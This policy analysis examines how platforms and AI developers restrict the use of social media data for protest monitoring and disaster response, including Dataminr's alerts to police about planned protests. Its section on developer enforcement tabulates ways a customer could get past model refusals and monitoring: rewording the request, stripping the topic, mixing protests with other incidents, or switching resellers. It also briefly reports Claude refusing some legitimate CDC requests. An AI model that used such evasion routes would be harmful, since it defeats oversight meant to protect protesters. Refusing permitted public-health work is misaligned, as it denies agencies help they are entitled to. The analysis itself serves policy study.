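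No comprehensive public record exists of which companies the platforms have penalized. A Twitter spokesperson said in 2021 that the company enforced its policies proactively, but Twitter released little about how it did so or with what results. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson asked the Federal Trade Commission to hold a public workshop with former Twitter and Meta employees to find out. Without such a record, it's hard to say whether the rules deter many vendors or whether the known cases are most of the enforcement. Those cases suggest that platforms usually act after a records request or a press inquiry.

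### Scraping and open platforms

All of these controls depend on the vendor using the API. Vendors can avoid them by scraping, which means copying posts from web pages automatically. A vendor that scrapes doesn't apply for approval or name its government customers, and the platform has no data feed to switch off. The platform can try to block the software, delete the accounts behind it or sue.

Meta sued Voyager Labs, whose software the Los Angeles police had tried in 2019, in January 2023. Voyager had told the police that it could analyse people's social networks and automatically flag "extremist threats", using pride in Arab heritage as one of the signs. In its complaint, Meta alleged that Voyager had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from about 600,000 Facebook users. The fake accounts helped Meta's case because anyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service.

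Scrapers that never log in are harder to stop. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled in Meta's lawsuit against the data collection company Bright Data that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. A platform can respond by showing posts only to logged-in users, as Twitter briefly did in mid-2023, but this also hides flood warnings from anyone without an account.

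X has tried to close the gap by contract. An enterprise customer that wants to leave must confirm in writing that it won't scrape X or help anyone else do so. This binds only companies that signed the licence. Breaches may also be hard to detect, since Levinson-Waldman and Dyson couldn't establish which of the six tools they found used an API and which scraped. Users who follow the rules are left at a disadvantage. A volunteer flood-mapping group has to pay and wait for approval, while a company willing to scrape can sell police the posts that X would have refused it.

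Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X, doesn't try to control access. It runs on an open protocol and publishes every public post in a live stream that anyone can read without an application or fee. A student could use the stream to build an earthquake detector in an afternoon, and a police department could use it just as easily to follow a march. Bluesky could block a reader, but the reader could return from another address or use someone else's copy of the stream.

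Open data therefore restores everything disaster teams lost on X, but it also means the platform can no longer restrict protest monitoring. It covers far fewer people, which limits both uses.

### What the rules and prices cost disaster work

Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would charge for its API, which had been mostly free. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, an assessment by a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, gives the prices that applied in 2025:

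| Plan | Price per month | Posts per month | Price per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 100 | None |
| Basic | $200 | 15,000 | 1.3 cents |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated |

X added a pay-per-use plan in 2026. NetLab UFRJ judged that it did not fundamentally change the structure and might cost some users more.

These limits rule out much of the disaster research described earlier. The Japanese earthquake detector searched Twitter every three seconds, but the free plan's main search allows one request every 15 minutes. By the next request, the shaking would be long over and the official announcement already on television. The Hurricane Harvey study collected 6.7 million posts, which would use up the Pro plan's allowance for nearly seven months. At the Pro price per post, they would cost about $33,500, more than the roughly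 $18,000 it would cost to have GPT-4o sort them.

Sharing data has become more expensive too. X lets researchers pass on large collections only as lists of post ID numbers, so the recipient has to request each post from X. Requesting a collection the size of HumAID, about 77,000 posts, would take six months and $1,200 on the Basic plan, or one month and $5,000 on Pro. The recipient could not retrieve any posts that their authors had deleted in the meantime.

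X's prices are an obstacle to collecting the posting histories of thousands of people, but hardly any obstacle to watching a few organisers. Disaster teams need a broad search because they don't know in advance who will report a collapsed bridge, while somebody following known activists needs very little data. The three accounts that ABTShield tracked for the Los Angeles police produced 1,400 tweets during the trial, about a tenth of what the $200 plan allows. Collecting the 4.6 million posts that Vieweg and colleagues gathered from people who had mentioned the Red River floods would take five months on the Pro plan and cost $25,000.

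X's rules for government customers add to the cost. A vendor that shows posts to an emergency office needs an enterprise plan, however small the county, because the office is a government body. Volunteers who built software to pass calls for help, with their locations, to the fire service seem to need one too. In 2020, Twitter asked vendors only to notify it of government customers. A vendor also can't buy an enterprise plan for hurricane season and then switch to a cheaper one, because customers who leave the enterprise plan need X's approval for a materially different use before they can join another plan.

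The enterprise licence also prohibits using posts "for machine learning or Artificial Intelligence", including all forms of training. Taken literally, this stops a vendor from running flood posts through a classifier or a language model for a county emergency office, though X may not have intended that. The licence's restrictions override any conflicting terms in a signed order. X can't be enforcing the clause literally against everyone, given that Dataminr describes its own product as AI, but a small vendor would be taking a risk by assuming that the clause doesn't apply to it. The standard agreement is narrower and bans only training or fine-tuning large general-purpose models.

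In May 2023, after public agencies complained about the new limits, Twitter (now X) restored free API access for verified government accounts that post weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notifications. This helped agencies send warnings, but not read residents' posts. X could extend the exemption to reading posts during a declared disaster, with a fixed area and end date. That would resemble the 90-day permission that the Department of Homeland Security gave its analysts after the Haiti earthquake.

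The Digital Services Act gives researchers in the European Union a separate right to request data from large platforms. X limits this access to research on systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, so a study of flood reports might not qualify. NetLab UFRJ applied for access in October 2025, and X rejected the application that December without giving a reason.

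## Dataminr First Alert and its rule against protest monitoring

Dataminr, a New York company, has unusually complete access to X. It buys the firehose, the full stream of public posts, and Twitter used to own part of the company. Its product for governments, First Alert, sends emergency alerts to fire services, emergency managers, police and the military. The contract terms forbid customers from using posts from X to follow protests, and in December 2020 a Dataminr employee told the Washington police that the company could not alert them to planned protests. Records from that police force and others show that Dataminr sent such alerts before and after that message.

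### How First Alert works

Customers pick topics and areas, and First Alert notifies them by app or email whenever it detects a matching event. They don't have to search for terms such as "flood" or the name of a march. Posts from X are the core of the product, but SAM Daily (2023), which republishes US government contract notices, puts the total at over 200,000 public sources. They include Telegram and Snapchat, as The Intercept has reported, and comments under news articles.

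Dataminr's alert *Crowd seen filling up Black Lives Matter Plaza in Washington, DC* (2020) shows what customers receive. The reporter Tom Sherwood posted a photo of the crowd at 12:04 p.m. on June 6, 2020, and the alert went to a city official three minutes later. It contained a one-line caption, the post, an estimated address, and a "verification" panel with Sherwood's account name, biography and follower count. Below that was a timeline of related posts, including one from a reporter in Arlington who called a march there peaceful. The panel can help a duty officer decide whether to believe a report of a flood, but at a protest it also shows police who posted.

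Dataminr said in 2020 that AI generated 97 percent of its alerts without human involvement, but insiders quoted in The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* said that people did most of the monitoring, by searching for keywords and scrolling through posts. Dataminr didn't say whether its figure applied to alerts for police. Both accounts could be true if software wrote many routine alerts while staff worked on the subjects that police cared about. Either way, the company could have excluded protests, because staff writing captions know when a post is about a march, and the software already sorts alerts by topic.

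Dataminr markets First Alert for natural disasters, transport accidents and health risks, and Emergency Tech Show's *Dataminr First Alert* lists emergency management first among its uses. There is little public evidence of how much it helps in a disaster. Forrester's *TEI Of Dataminr First Alert*, a study that Dataminr promotes, values the product's financial benefits at $1.4 million. About 2 percent of that ($21,500) comes from faster first response, while 70 percent comes from identifying relevant events sooner. The six people Forrester interviewed worked in education, law enforcement, legal services and defence, and none worked for an emergency management agency.

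### What Dataminr gave up in 2016

Until late 2016, Dataminr sold governments a more powerful tool. The ACLU's *Twitter Cuts Off Fusion Spy Centers' Access to Social Media Surveillance Tool* describes the Geospatial Analysis Application, which the group found at the fusion center for the Los Angeles area. Its users could search billions of current and past posts by keyword and place, and could focus on journalists or organizations. A brochure for the tool used a student protest as an example.

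That December, Twitter told the ACLU that Dataminr had closed all fusion center accounts and would stop selling surveillance tools to any government customer. Dataminr continued to sell its news alerts to police. According to The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr*, Twitter promised that Dataminr would no longer support "direct access by fusion centers" to information such as post locations. Dataminr also withdrew its geospatial analysis product from customers who support first responders.

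This made the product much less like Geofeedia, because police could no longer run their own searches of the whole platform. Dataminr now decided which alerts were worth sending, so the rule against protest monitoring depended mainly on the company's own choices.

### The Washington police become a customer

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began a free trial within weeks. In a sales email, *Thank you and next steps with Dataminr*, Long (2017) recalled that about 40 police staff had accounts from January into February 2017, a period that included Donald Trump's inauguration and the Women's March. According to StateScoop's *Over decade of Washington, D.C., protests, police scanned social media for 'disrupters'*, the police searched for terms such as "riots" and collected posts about both events.

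The department's own rules were broad enough to allow this. The Metropolitan Police Department's *Criminal Research Specialist* (2014), a policy for its analysts, let them gather anything from public profiles that was useful for "situational assessment reports", but barred them from following or befriending anyone.

The contract Dataminr offered in October 2017 was not much stricter. It forbade surveillance that would require a subpoena or court order, or that would violate Twitter users' reasonable expectations of privacy. Following a march announced in a public post probably would not break either rule. The terms didn't mention protests, although Twitter's developer agreement had named them since June. They referred customers to Twitter's developer policy only "if applicable". Dataminr could audit a customer once a year, and Twitter could enforce its own terms against the customer directly.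 The draft service agreement also included a search panel with a "geographic rendering of activity", ten months after Dataminr had given up its map tool for police. That may have been standard text written for newsrooms and other clients.

Metropolitan Police Department emails suggest that its planned purchase of seven Dataminr licences for $47,950 fell through, although accounts of the case usually say that the police bought them. Earlier emails in *Order No. PO580241* (Deville and Montagna, 2018) include a purchase order for that amount, charged to a homeland security grant, and a plan to give the department's "fusion desk" two licences per shift. The two sides never settled the contract, and in October 2018 Dataminr wrote that it could not go ahead and that its price quote had expired.

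Washington returned to Dataminr in 2020. On May 29, four days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Washington's chief data officer wrote that Dataminr "would be very handy" if similar protests broke out in Washington. The city's technology office bought 50 licences for about $200,000 and gave 45 of them to the Homeland Security and Emergency Management Agency.

Truthout's *Documents Expose How DC Police Surveil Protest Activity, Social Media Profiles*, which republishes a Brennan Center analysis, describes that agency as a fusion center that the police belong to. Selling to it may not have broken the 2016 promise, which covered only "direct access". But a vendor can't easily refuse to sell to fusion centers while still serving emergency managers when one office does both jobs.

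### Alerts during the George Floyd protests

The Intercept quotes alerts that the Minneapolis police received in the spring of 2020. One included a bystander's photo of a "peaceful protest" at a stadium, and Dataminr's staff had added the block and street. Another reported protesters sitting in a road in front of security officers. A third repeated a discredited claim that the investor George Soros was paying for the protests.

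In internal documents from the same period, Dataminr told staff to look for lethal force by or against police, property damage, and widespread arson or looting. Those are reasonable subjects for a public safety service, but the stadium photo fits none of them. Dataminr also kept a schedule of dozens of protests, with starting times and places, in cities from Detroit to York, Pennsylvania. The documents don't show whether the schedule was for police or for news clients, who would also have wanted one.

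The Los Angeles police said they had tried Dataminr but hadn't used it in connection with the protests. L.A. Taco's *Official Emails Show That LAPD Worked With A Controversial Social Media Surveillance* (2021) reported on hundreds of emails that contradicted this.

The largest set of alerts comes from Washington, where police received 160,000 emails from Dataminr between June 2020 and May 2022, or over 220 a day, although some may be copies of one alert sent to several people. Most probably had nothing to do with protests, but Truthout describes some about planned demonstrations. One included the profile of a recent college graduate with fewer than 100 followers who had posted an update about the event.

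### The December 2020 refusal

On December 19, 2020, a lieutenant in the Washington police intelligence branch wrote to Dataminr to complain about an alert that placed a killing on Vine Street in Washington, though it had probably happened in Baltimore. The lieutenant added that officers were seeing a lot of talk about a big protest on January 6 and had found it by hand before First Alert picked it up. Two earlier protests linked to the January 6 protest had turned violent, so the lieutenant asked for extra "filters or triggers" to find more.

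Two days later, Albanese (2020) replied for Dataminr in *Man found dead inside parked car on 1900 block of Vine Street*: "we cannot alert on the planning or scheduling of protests or demonstrations." Albanese explained that the social media partners' terms and the company's contract with the city both required this restriction. The company could alert on "public safety concerns" connected with such events, and Albanese promised to ask the product team to watch for those.

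The lieutenant replied within three minutes, accepted the limit and explained that the police were more worried about threats of "armed protests" and people bringing guns to the city (Metropolitan Police Department, *Man found dead inside parked car on 1900 block of Vine Street*, 2020).

This is the clearest known statement of the rule by anyone at Dataminr. The rule seems workable, and both sides apparently understood it. It would allow an alert for a post about bringing a rifle to the Capitol but not for one giving the time and place of a rally.

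### Notices before and after

The table lists Albanese's answer alongside messages in which Dataminr told police about protests that hadn't started. The Intercept obtained the Minneapolis, Marshals and Los Angeles records through public records requests.

| Date | Customer | What Dataminr sent |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Minneapolis police | The Facebook event page of a protest |
| December 21, 2020 | Washington police | The refusal to alert on planned protests |
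| March 1, 2022 | Washington police | Time and place of a rally against COVID-19 restrictions, 13 minutes ahead |
| May 3, 2022 | US Marshals Service | A post about an abortion rights protest in Manhattan later that day |
| June 24, 2022 | US Marshals Service | Meeting point and time for a march to Justice Clarence Thomas's home |
| October 12, 2023 | Los Angeles police | Time and place of a protest at the Israeli consulate, two days ahead |
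| October 17, 2023 | Los Angeles police | Time and place of a protest in Philadelphia that day |

The March 2022 message is the most significant because it went to the police department that had received the refusal. Dataminr's *Rally against COVID-19 coronavirus restrictions planned for around 12:00 noon* (2022) includes "planned" in its subject line. Its sources were a reporter's video on Twitter and a local television station, and its timeline began at 11:20 with a post saying protesters were to gather. Dataminr filed it under "Public Infrastructure Disruption", but the email mentions no weapon, threat or blocked road.

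The notice was probably of little use to the police, who already compiled their own lists of upcoming protests. The Metropolitan Police Department's *Demonstration Reports* (2022) list protests from permit applications and Facebook event pages, with the number of people who had said they would attend. The records that contain Albanese's email include a similar list from June 2020, which also drew on Instagram and Twitter. If Dataminr had kept to its rule, the police would still have known about many demonstrations in advance.

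#### The Marshals

The US Marshals Service protects federal courts and judges, and its Dataminr alerts covered the months when the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Marshals Spied on Abortion Protesters Using Dataminr*, the service received notice of dozens of protests, before and during them. It had good reason to want to know about some of these, such as a march to a justice's house, because in June 2022 police had arrested an armed man near the home of another justice, Brett Kavanaugh, whom he had threatened to kill.

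The Marshals' need for alerts about protests at a Manhattan church and a Brooklyn arena is less clear. The church was more than a mile from the nearest courthouse, and the Marshals received five updates in 47 minutes about a protest there. They subscribed to topics with names like "SCOTUS Mentions" and "Public Safety Critical Events", which suggests that they hadn't asked for alerts about abortion protests and received them because the topics were so broad.

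Very few of the alerts contained anything like a threat. One flagged post, from a fan account for the actor Timothée Chalamet, said "i would destroy the met gala", roughly meaning that the poster would outshine everyone there. The Marshals released only about 800 of nearly 5,000 relevant pages, so nobody outside the service can say what share of its alerts concerned protests.

#### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles records run from October 2023 to April 2024, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X. They show alerts about more than 50 protests, including some about the war in Gaza, and Dataminr flagged at least a dozen before they happened. Some feeds had titles such as "LA demonstrations" and "Domestic Demonstrations Awareness", so someone had set up First Alert to follow protests as a topic. Police also received alerts from Philadelphia, Boston and Oregon, but The Intercept could not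 tell whether they had meant to.

The October 12 consulate notice was an email from a Dataminr account manager, not an automatic alert. It went to three officers under the subject line "FYSA" (for your situational awareness) and gave the time, the place and a link to a post by a university professor. The manager had read about a protest and thought the police should know, which is hard to explain as a software error. Neither Dataminr nor the police responded to The Intercept, and it isn't clear whether officers had asked for such messages.

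### Are news alerts surveillance?

Dataminr and Twitter have never accepted that First Alert is a surveillance tool. They mainly argue that the posts are public and that telling people about them is news. When The Intercept asked about a post showing protesters at a particular place in Minneapolis, Dataminr spokesperson Kerry McGee said the company had flagged it because of traffic, and that a local news organization would also report a blocked intersection.

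Dataminr also says that First Alert gives governments no means to profile social media users, analyse their networks or plot their posts on a map, and that every government customer has access to the same alerts. Jason Wilcox, an executive vice president, told staff in June 2020 that other companies follow what a person says over time and "we do not do that". He argued that the alerts help people respond faster when lives are at stake and also expose police who abuse their power. Twitter saw a "societal benefit" in using public posts for first responders and disaster relief. It told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Gadgets 360, that it had audited Dataminr's products and found no breach of its ban on surveillance.

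Some of this is persuasive, since a march that closes a main road does delay ambulances, and a fire service would want to know which road. The public evidence also suggests that Dataminr focused more on events, and less on people, than Geofeedia or Voyager did. But its traffic reports weren't always right. The journalist Talia Jane, whose posts Dataminr passed to the Los Angeles police, said that one alert blamed protesters for closing a Manhattan road that police had closed.

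Critics reply that forwarding public information to police is surveillance, whatever the sender calls it. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police use of data, pointed out that if officers did the tracking of protesters themselves, everyone would call it government surveillance. Jennifer Granick of the ACLU told The Intercept that there is a "world of difference" between reading some public posts and having a service that indexes, stores and aggregates them. Without such a service, police would have to choose what to work on, and would probably choose crime over political talk. Dataminr's marketing supports the point about scale. The company told police that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1 percent of the data it takes in each day.

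A Dataminr source objected that tracking protests means tracking protesters. The alerts include account names, and according to the source, nothing in First Alert stops police from searching the alerts they have received for a term such as "#BLM".

The ACLU of Northern California and three other groups (2020) asked Twitter to stop its developers from doing any business with law enforcement. Such a ban would have ended police alerts about marches, but also those about fires and floods.

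Dataminr's customer terms, as of September 2024, forbid customers to use Twitter content for surveillance, and list tracking, alerting on or otherwise monitoring protests, rallies and community organizing meetings as examples. The dispute over the word "surveillance" therefore matters less than it seems when deciding whether customers kept to their contracts, since an alert about a rally can be news and still count as surveillance under these terms. The argument that such alerts are news is a reason to write a different rule, but it applies mostly to events already happening, such as a protest blocking an intersection, rather than to a protest planned for two days later.

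### Why the rule and the alerts disagree

A change of policy after the 2020 refusal could explain only some of Dataminr's advance notices, because the company sent them before the refusal as well as after it. X's public terms banned monitoring protests throughout, and Twitter had already loosened their wording by March 2020, nine months before Albanese wrote. Dataminr's customer terms still contained the ban in 2024, though the company could have relaxed its internal practice without telling anyone.

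The platform may also have approved an exception, which its terms have allowed since 2020. The enterprise contracts are confidential, so outsiders wouldn't know. An exception would be consistent with Twitter's statement that its audits had found nothing wrong. But Dataminr doesn't appear to have mentioned one, although reporters have asked several times how its alerts fit the ban and citing an exception would have been an easy answer. When asked about the Marshals, the company said that First Alert "fully complies" with the policies of Twitter and its other data providers. Even an exception for Dataminr might not release police from their own contracts.

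Albanese cited the contract with Washington, so other customers may have had different terms. That could explain the Marshals and Los Angeles, but not the March 2022 notice to the Washington police, unless the city had signed new terms by then. Special terms are also unlikely in general, because Dataminr told Washington in 2017 that the section on Twitter content was not negotiable. The Cabinet Office's *Short Form Agreement for the Supply of Goods and Services*, an undated British government contract for First Alert, contains the same ban on monitoring protests as the company's standard terms.

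That leaves the possibility that Dataminr had the rule and didn't keep it. One notice could be an accident, but these went to four agencies over more than three years. It seems more likely that staff stated the rule when a customer raised the subject, but nobody had reliably built it into the alerts. The contract did little to prevent this. The British version lets Dataminr check a customer's compliance once a year and suspend a customer that breaks the terms, but that doesn't stop Dataminr itself from sending police an alert about a march.

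The way Dataminr sorted events probably contributed. It filed the March 2022 rally under infrastructure disruption, and almost any march disrupts a road. If staff and software treat every protest as a possible disruption, the exception for public safety concerns covers nearly everything the rule was supposed to exclude. This doesn't explain the email about the consulate, in which the account manager apparently gave no safety reason.

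The documents that could show which explanation is correct are not public: X's agreement with Dataminr, the terms Washington signed in 2020, the instructions Dataminr gave its staff about planned protests, and Twitter's audit. The records also contain almost nothing about what police did with the alerts. Police made hundreds of arrests at pro-Palestinian protests in southern California, but nobody has shown that a First Alert message led to any of them.

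### Contracts and products in 2026

Dataminr has kept its government business despite the reporting on protests. FDNY's *Dataminr First Alert Licenses* (2026) records that New York's fire department renewed its licences in April for $75,399. The New York State Police placed orders in 2024 and 2025, according to the procurement database Starbridge. Dataminr (2024) announced that states, local governments and schools could buy First Alert through a reseller's existing contract.

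The US military is a much larger customer. HigherGov's *Dataminr, Inc. First Alert V2 Software* describes a September 2024 purchase that the government made without competition because, it said, only Dataminr met its need to "tailor alerts". Dataminr had told The Intercept in 2020 that it provided no custom solutions to any government. Both statements can be true if tailoring means that customers set their own filters, but customers can create a feed called "LA demonstrations" with filters alone.

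In a September 2026 notice, *Dataminr, Inc. First Alert Advanced*, the Defense Information Systems Agency announced a plan to buy 50 licences for up to five years, with an option for 21 more. The new version adds "tactical predictive intelligence" and AI agents that use public sources to check and expand on reports. Dataminr is also bringing such agents to corporate customers through Crisis24, a risk management company, and plans to combine its alerts with each client's internal data.

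These features make the rule on protests harder to apply. Albanese's distinction between planning and public safety suits a product that reports single events, but forecasts cover events that haven't happened yet. An agent asked for context on a march could easily collect the organisers' names and earlier posts, which Dataminr has always said its product doesn't do. If a police force then added its own records, the result would be close to the tracking of individuals that Twitter's 2016 rules were meant to stop. Dataminr could instruct its agents to skip protests, but customers and the public would have to trust that it had done so.

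## What AI developers forbid and how they enforce it

A vendor that sells alerts can use its own AI or send posts to a model that another company operates. In the second case, the model's developer can also refuse to help monitor protests. Developers publish usage policies and can cut off customers who break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have written more about surveillance than Google, xAI or Meta, but their policies mention neither protests nor disasters. Both restrict tracking people much more than monitoring events.

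### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, require customers to get OpenAI's approval before using its models for law enforcement, intelligence or national security. The policies also ban classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling them and inferring sensitive attributes. Political views would normally count as sensitive.

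A police force has to ask OpenAI for permission before using its models to sort posts about a march. It may also have to ask before sorting posts about a flood, if OpenAI treats an evacuation as law enforcement. A security company that uses the models to map the same march for a shopping centre apparently doesn't have to ask.

OpenAI comes closest to a rule on protests in its principles for national security partnerships, which also cover police. It refuses to support "mass domestic surveillance", which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights. A police department whose own rules let analysts read public posts could argue that its monitoring is authorized. OpenAI also bans "demobilization activities" along with political campaigning, but its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning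 as producing or distributing messages at scale, so reading posts to find a march wouldn't count.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. It bars customers from tracking a person without consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, even through data collected earlier. Customers also may not use Claude, Anthropic's model, to suggest whom police should investigate or arrest, or to improve another tool's surveillance capabilities. The policy allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" as long as it doesn't serve a banned purpose. Hourly counts, by neighbourhood, of posts about a march would probably qualify.

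| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency office maps flood reports | Allowed | Allowed |
| Police map posts about a march, without names | Only with approval | Probably allowed, unless it impairs civil liberties |
| A security company maps the same posts | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Police follow an organiser's posts | Only with approval, and profiling is banned | Banned without the organiser's consent |
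| Software suggests whom to investigate | Only with approval and human review | Banned |
| Software infers people's political views from their posts | Banned | No explicit ban, except when the inference uses biometric data |

Before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Gizmodo relayed a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the company's rules. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it still supported "back-office and analytical" police work. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, from monitoring people's online activities without notice or consent. If Dataminr's new agents ran on Claude, gathering an organiser's earlier posts as background to a march would break that rule.

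The other developers have written less. Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but lets Google make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm, which could cover disaster work. xAI's January 2025 policy bans violating a person's privacy but doesn't mention surveillance. Meta's April 2025 policy for Llama 4 bans collecting or inferring sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. It also bans military use and espionage, although in November 2024 Meta had allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. None of the three policies mentions protests.

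#### Exceptions for emergencies and governments

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a general exception for emergencies. Both let customers infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, but neither extends this to finding a missing person. Somebody who posts an address and asks for help has presumably agreed to be found, but an elderly man whose neighbour posts that he is trapped upstairs has not, and a literal reading of Anthropic's tracking rule could cover him. Anthropic seems very unlikely to enforce the rule that way, but a cautious vendor might want written confirmation.

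Government customers can negotiate exceptions to these rules. OpenAI can exempt a particular partner from "certain restrictions" for an approved use, though it doesn't list which ones. Anthropic can write contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the rules to an agency's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Either route could give an emergency agency permission for rescue work or a police force permission for more monitoring.

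### Two posts that look alike

A customer's software might send a model thousands of posts and ask for the place, time and number of people in each. The model would return "Main and Fifth, 6 pm, 200 people" for both "Water waist-deep at Main and Fifth since 6 pm, about 200 people stuck on the bridge" and "Crowd at Main and Fifth since 6 pm, about 200 people marching on the bridge".

A model can easily tell posts about disasters from posts about protests, so a developer could train it to refuse to process posts about protests. But that would also stop newspapers, transit offices rerouting buses, ambulance services and rights groups that count protests from using it. A request shows its topic, but not who will read the results or why. X bans everyone from monitoring protests, while OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to judge the purpose of the monitoring, which is harder to see than the topic.

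A customer can also hide the topic. It could filter posts for protests on its own computer and send the model only the sentence with the place and number. Or it could ask the model for any event likely to block a road, which covers both posts. Dataminr similarly filed a planned rally under infrastructure disruption, apparently without trying to hide anything.

Reviewing all of an account's traffic reveals more than reviewing a single request. If an account extracts meeting points from 10,000 protest posts a week, and its standing instructions mention officers or a watch list, a reviewer would have good reason to ask questions. This kind of review works best when customers describe their product honestly or carelessly, and works badly when the account processes a feed of all incidents in a city, where marches might be one item in fifty.

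### How developers enforce their rules

Developers combine several means of enforcement, which give them very different views of what a customer is doing.

| Means | What the developer can see | How a protest monitor could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the customer promises | Break the promise where the developer can't check |
| Customer vetting | Who the customer is and the use it describes | Leave out its police clients |
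| Refusal by the model | Possibly nothing, since the model can refuse without anyone reviewing the request | Reword the request or remove the topic |
| Automated checks on traffic | Requests and answers, or scores computed from them | Mix marches with other incidents |
| Account ban | The account's past activity | Open another account or change supplier |
| Rules for resellers | Sometimes only the reseller | Buy through a platform that checks less |

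OpenAI used to require customers to register their applications. According to the change log in its usage policy, it replaced this requirement with automated and manual monitoring in November 2022. Its November 2026 rules set out approval requirements for police and intelligence uses, so it now vets the customers most likely to monitor protests. Approval depends on customers disclosing what they do, and ABTShield, for example, may not have told Twitter about its police client.

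#### What Anthropic could see at the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuits against the US government produced an unusually detailed account of the safeguards on the commercial version of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in, and requires users to agree to the usage policy.

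National security agencies used a different version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. It had a safeguard that scored each request for risk, but the safeguard couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual and that the company couldn't directly see how the department used the model. If an analyst there had asked Claude Gov to summarize posts about a march, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody told the company.

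The same order shows how refusals can interfere with emergency work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Disaster staff could have similar trouble if developers trained their models to refuse requests about crowds or people's locations.

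Anthropic already lets security researchers and life scientists apply to have certain safeguards adjusted for their work. It could offer emergency managers the same, but this would help only if the model refused to extract a place and a time from a post. Claude's cybersecurity safeguards are meant to prevent tasks that are dangerous in themselves, while almost every customer needs this kind of extraction.

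#### Buying through somebody else

Anthropic's policy covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers, authorized resellers or other companies' products. Anthropic's terms for sales through the reseller Carahsoft also bind government buyers to the policy. Companies need OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models, but not to build a model into an application. A monitoring vendor with its own dashboard would therefore be exempt from that rule, though it would still need approval to serve police.

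A developer can't necessarily monitor a reseller's customers, even if its rules bind them. If a cloud provider runs the model, that provider may hold the records that would reveal misuse. Customers may also learn of new rules late. The cloud provider Databricks hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* captured in November 2025, so a customer who relied on it would miss the changes made in November 2026.

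### Accounts that OpenAI has banned

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a social media monitoring tool that they claimed was for Chinese security forces. One of the tool's main purposes was to find calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. The users had used ChatGPT to help with code and sales material. The tool seemed to run on a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so OpenAI could end the users' access to ChatGPT but couldn't shut down the tool.

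Later that year, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described more cases. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said it was for a government client. Another wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records, to give early warning of travel by people the proposal classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring.

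Two other users asked about individual people. One wanted to know who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and the other wanted to know who had organised a petition in Mongolia. According to OpenAI, its models returned only public information, which included neither the funding sources nor the organisers' names. OpenAI doesn't say that the models refused, so they may have looked for the answers and not found them. A model with better search tools might have succeeded.

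In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT for help with reports on covert operations against critics of the government. Again, OpenAI mainly saw documents about an operation rather than the operation itself.

These cases show that OpenAI reviews accounts and acts on what it finds, even when a user asks only for a sales brochure. They are weaker evidence of how much monitoring it catches. OpenAI called the 2025 cases a limited snapshot and thought they reflected individual use of ChatGPT rather than adoption by an institution. It couldn't confirm that any Chinese agency had used the tools. The users it caught had described political surveillance in plain words. An operator who sent only short requests to extract information would have given OpenAI much less to notice.

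The users in these cases also had apparent links to a foreign government that OpenAI openly regards as authoritarian. An American vendor with police customers would have a contract, lawyers and perhaps OpenAI's approval. The published cases don't show what OpenAI would do if that vendor's alerts began to include protest marches.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US government

Anthropic refused a government customer over surveillance, although the dispute was with the military rather than the police. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

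Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first argument also applies to public posts, since AI lets police analyze more posts about a march than officers could read.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Defense Department, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to the department's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude a supplier.

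The president's order extended well beyond the military and covered the Federal Emergency Management Agency, so a dispute about weapons and surveillance would have ended any use of Claude by federal disaster staff.

#### Two courts, two answers

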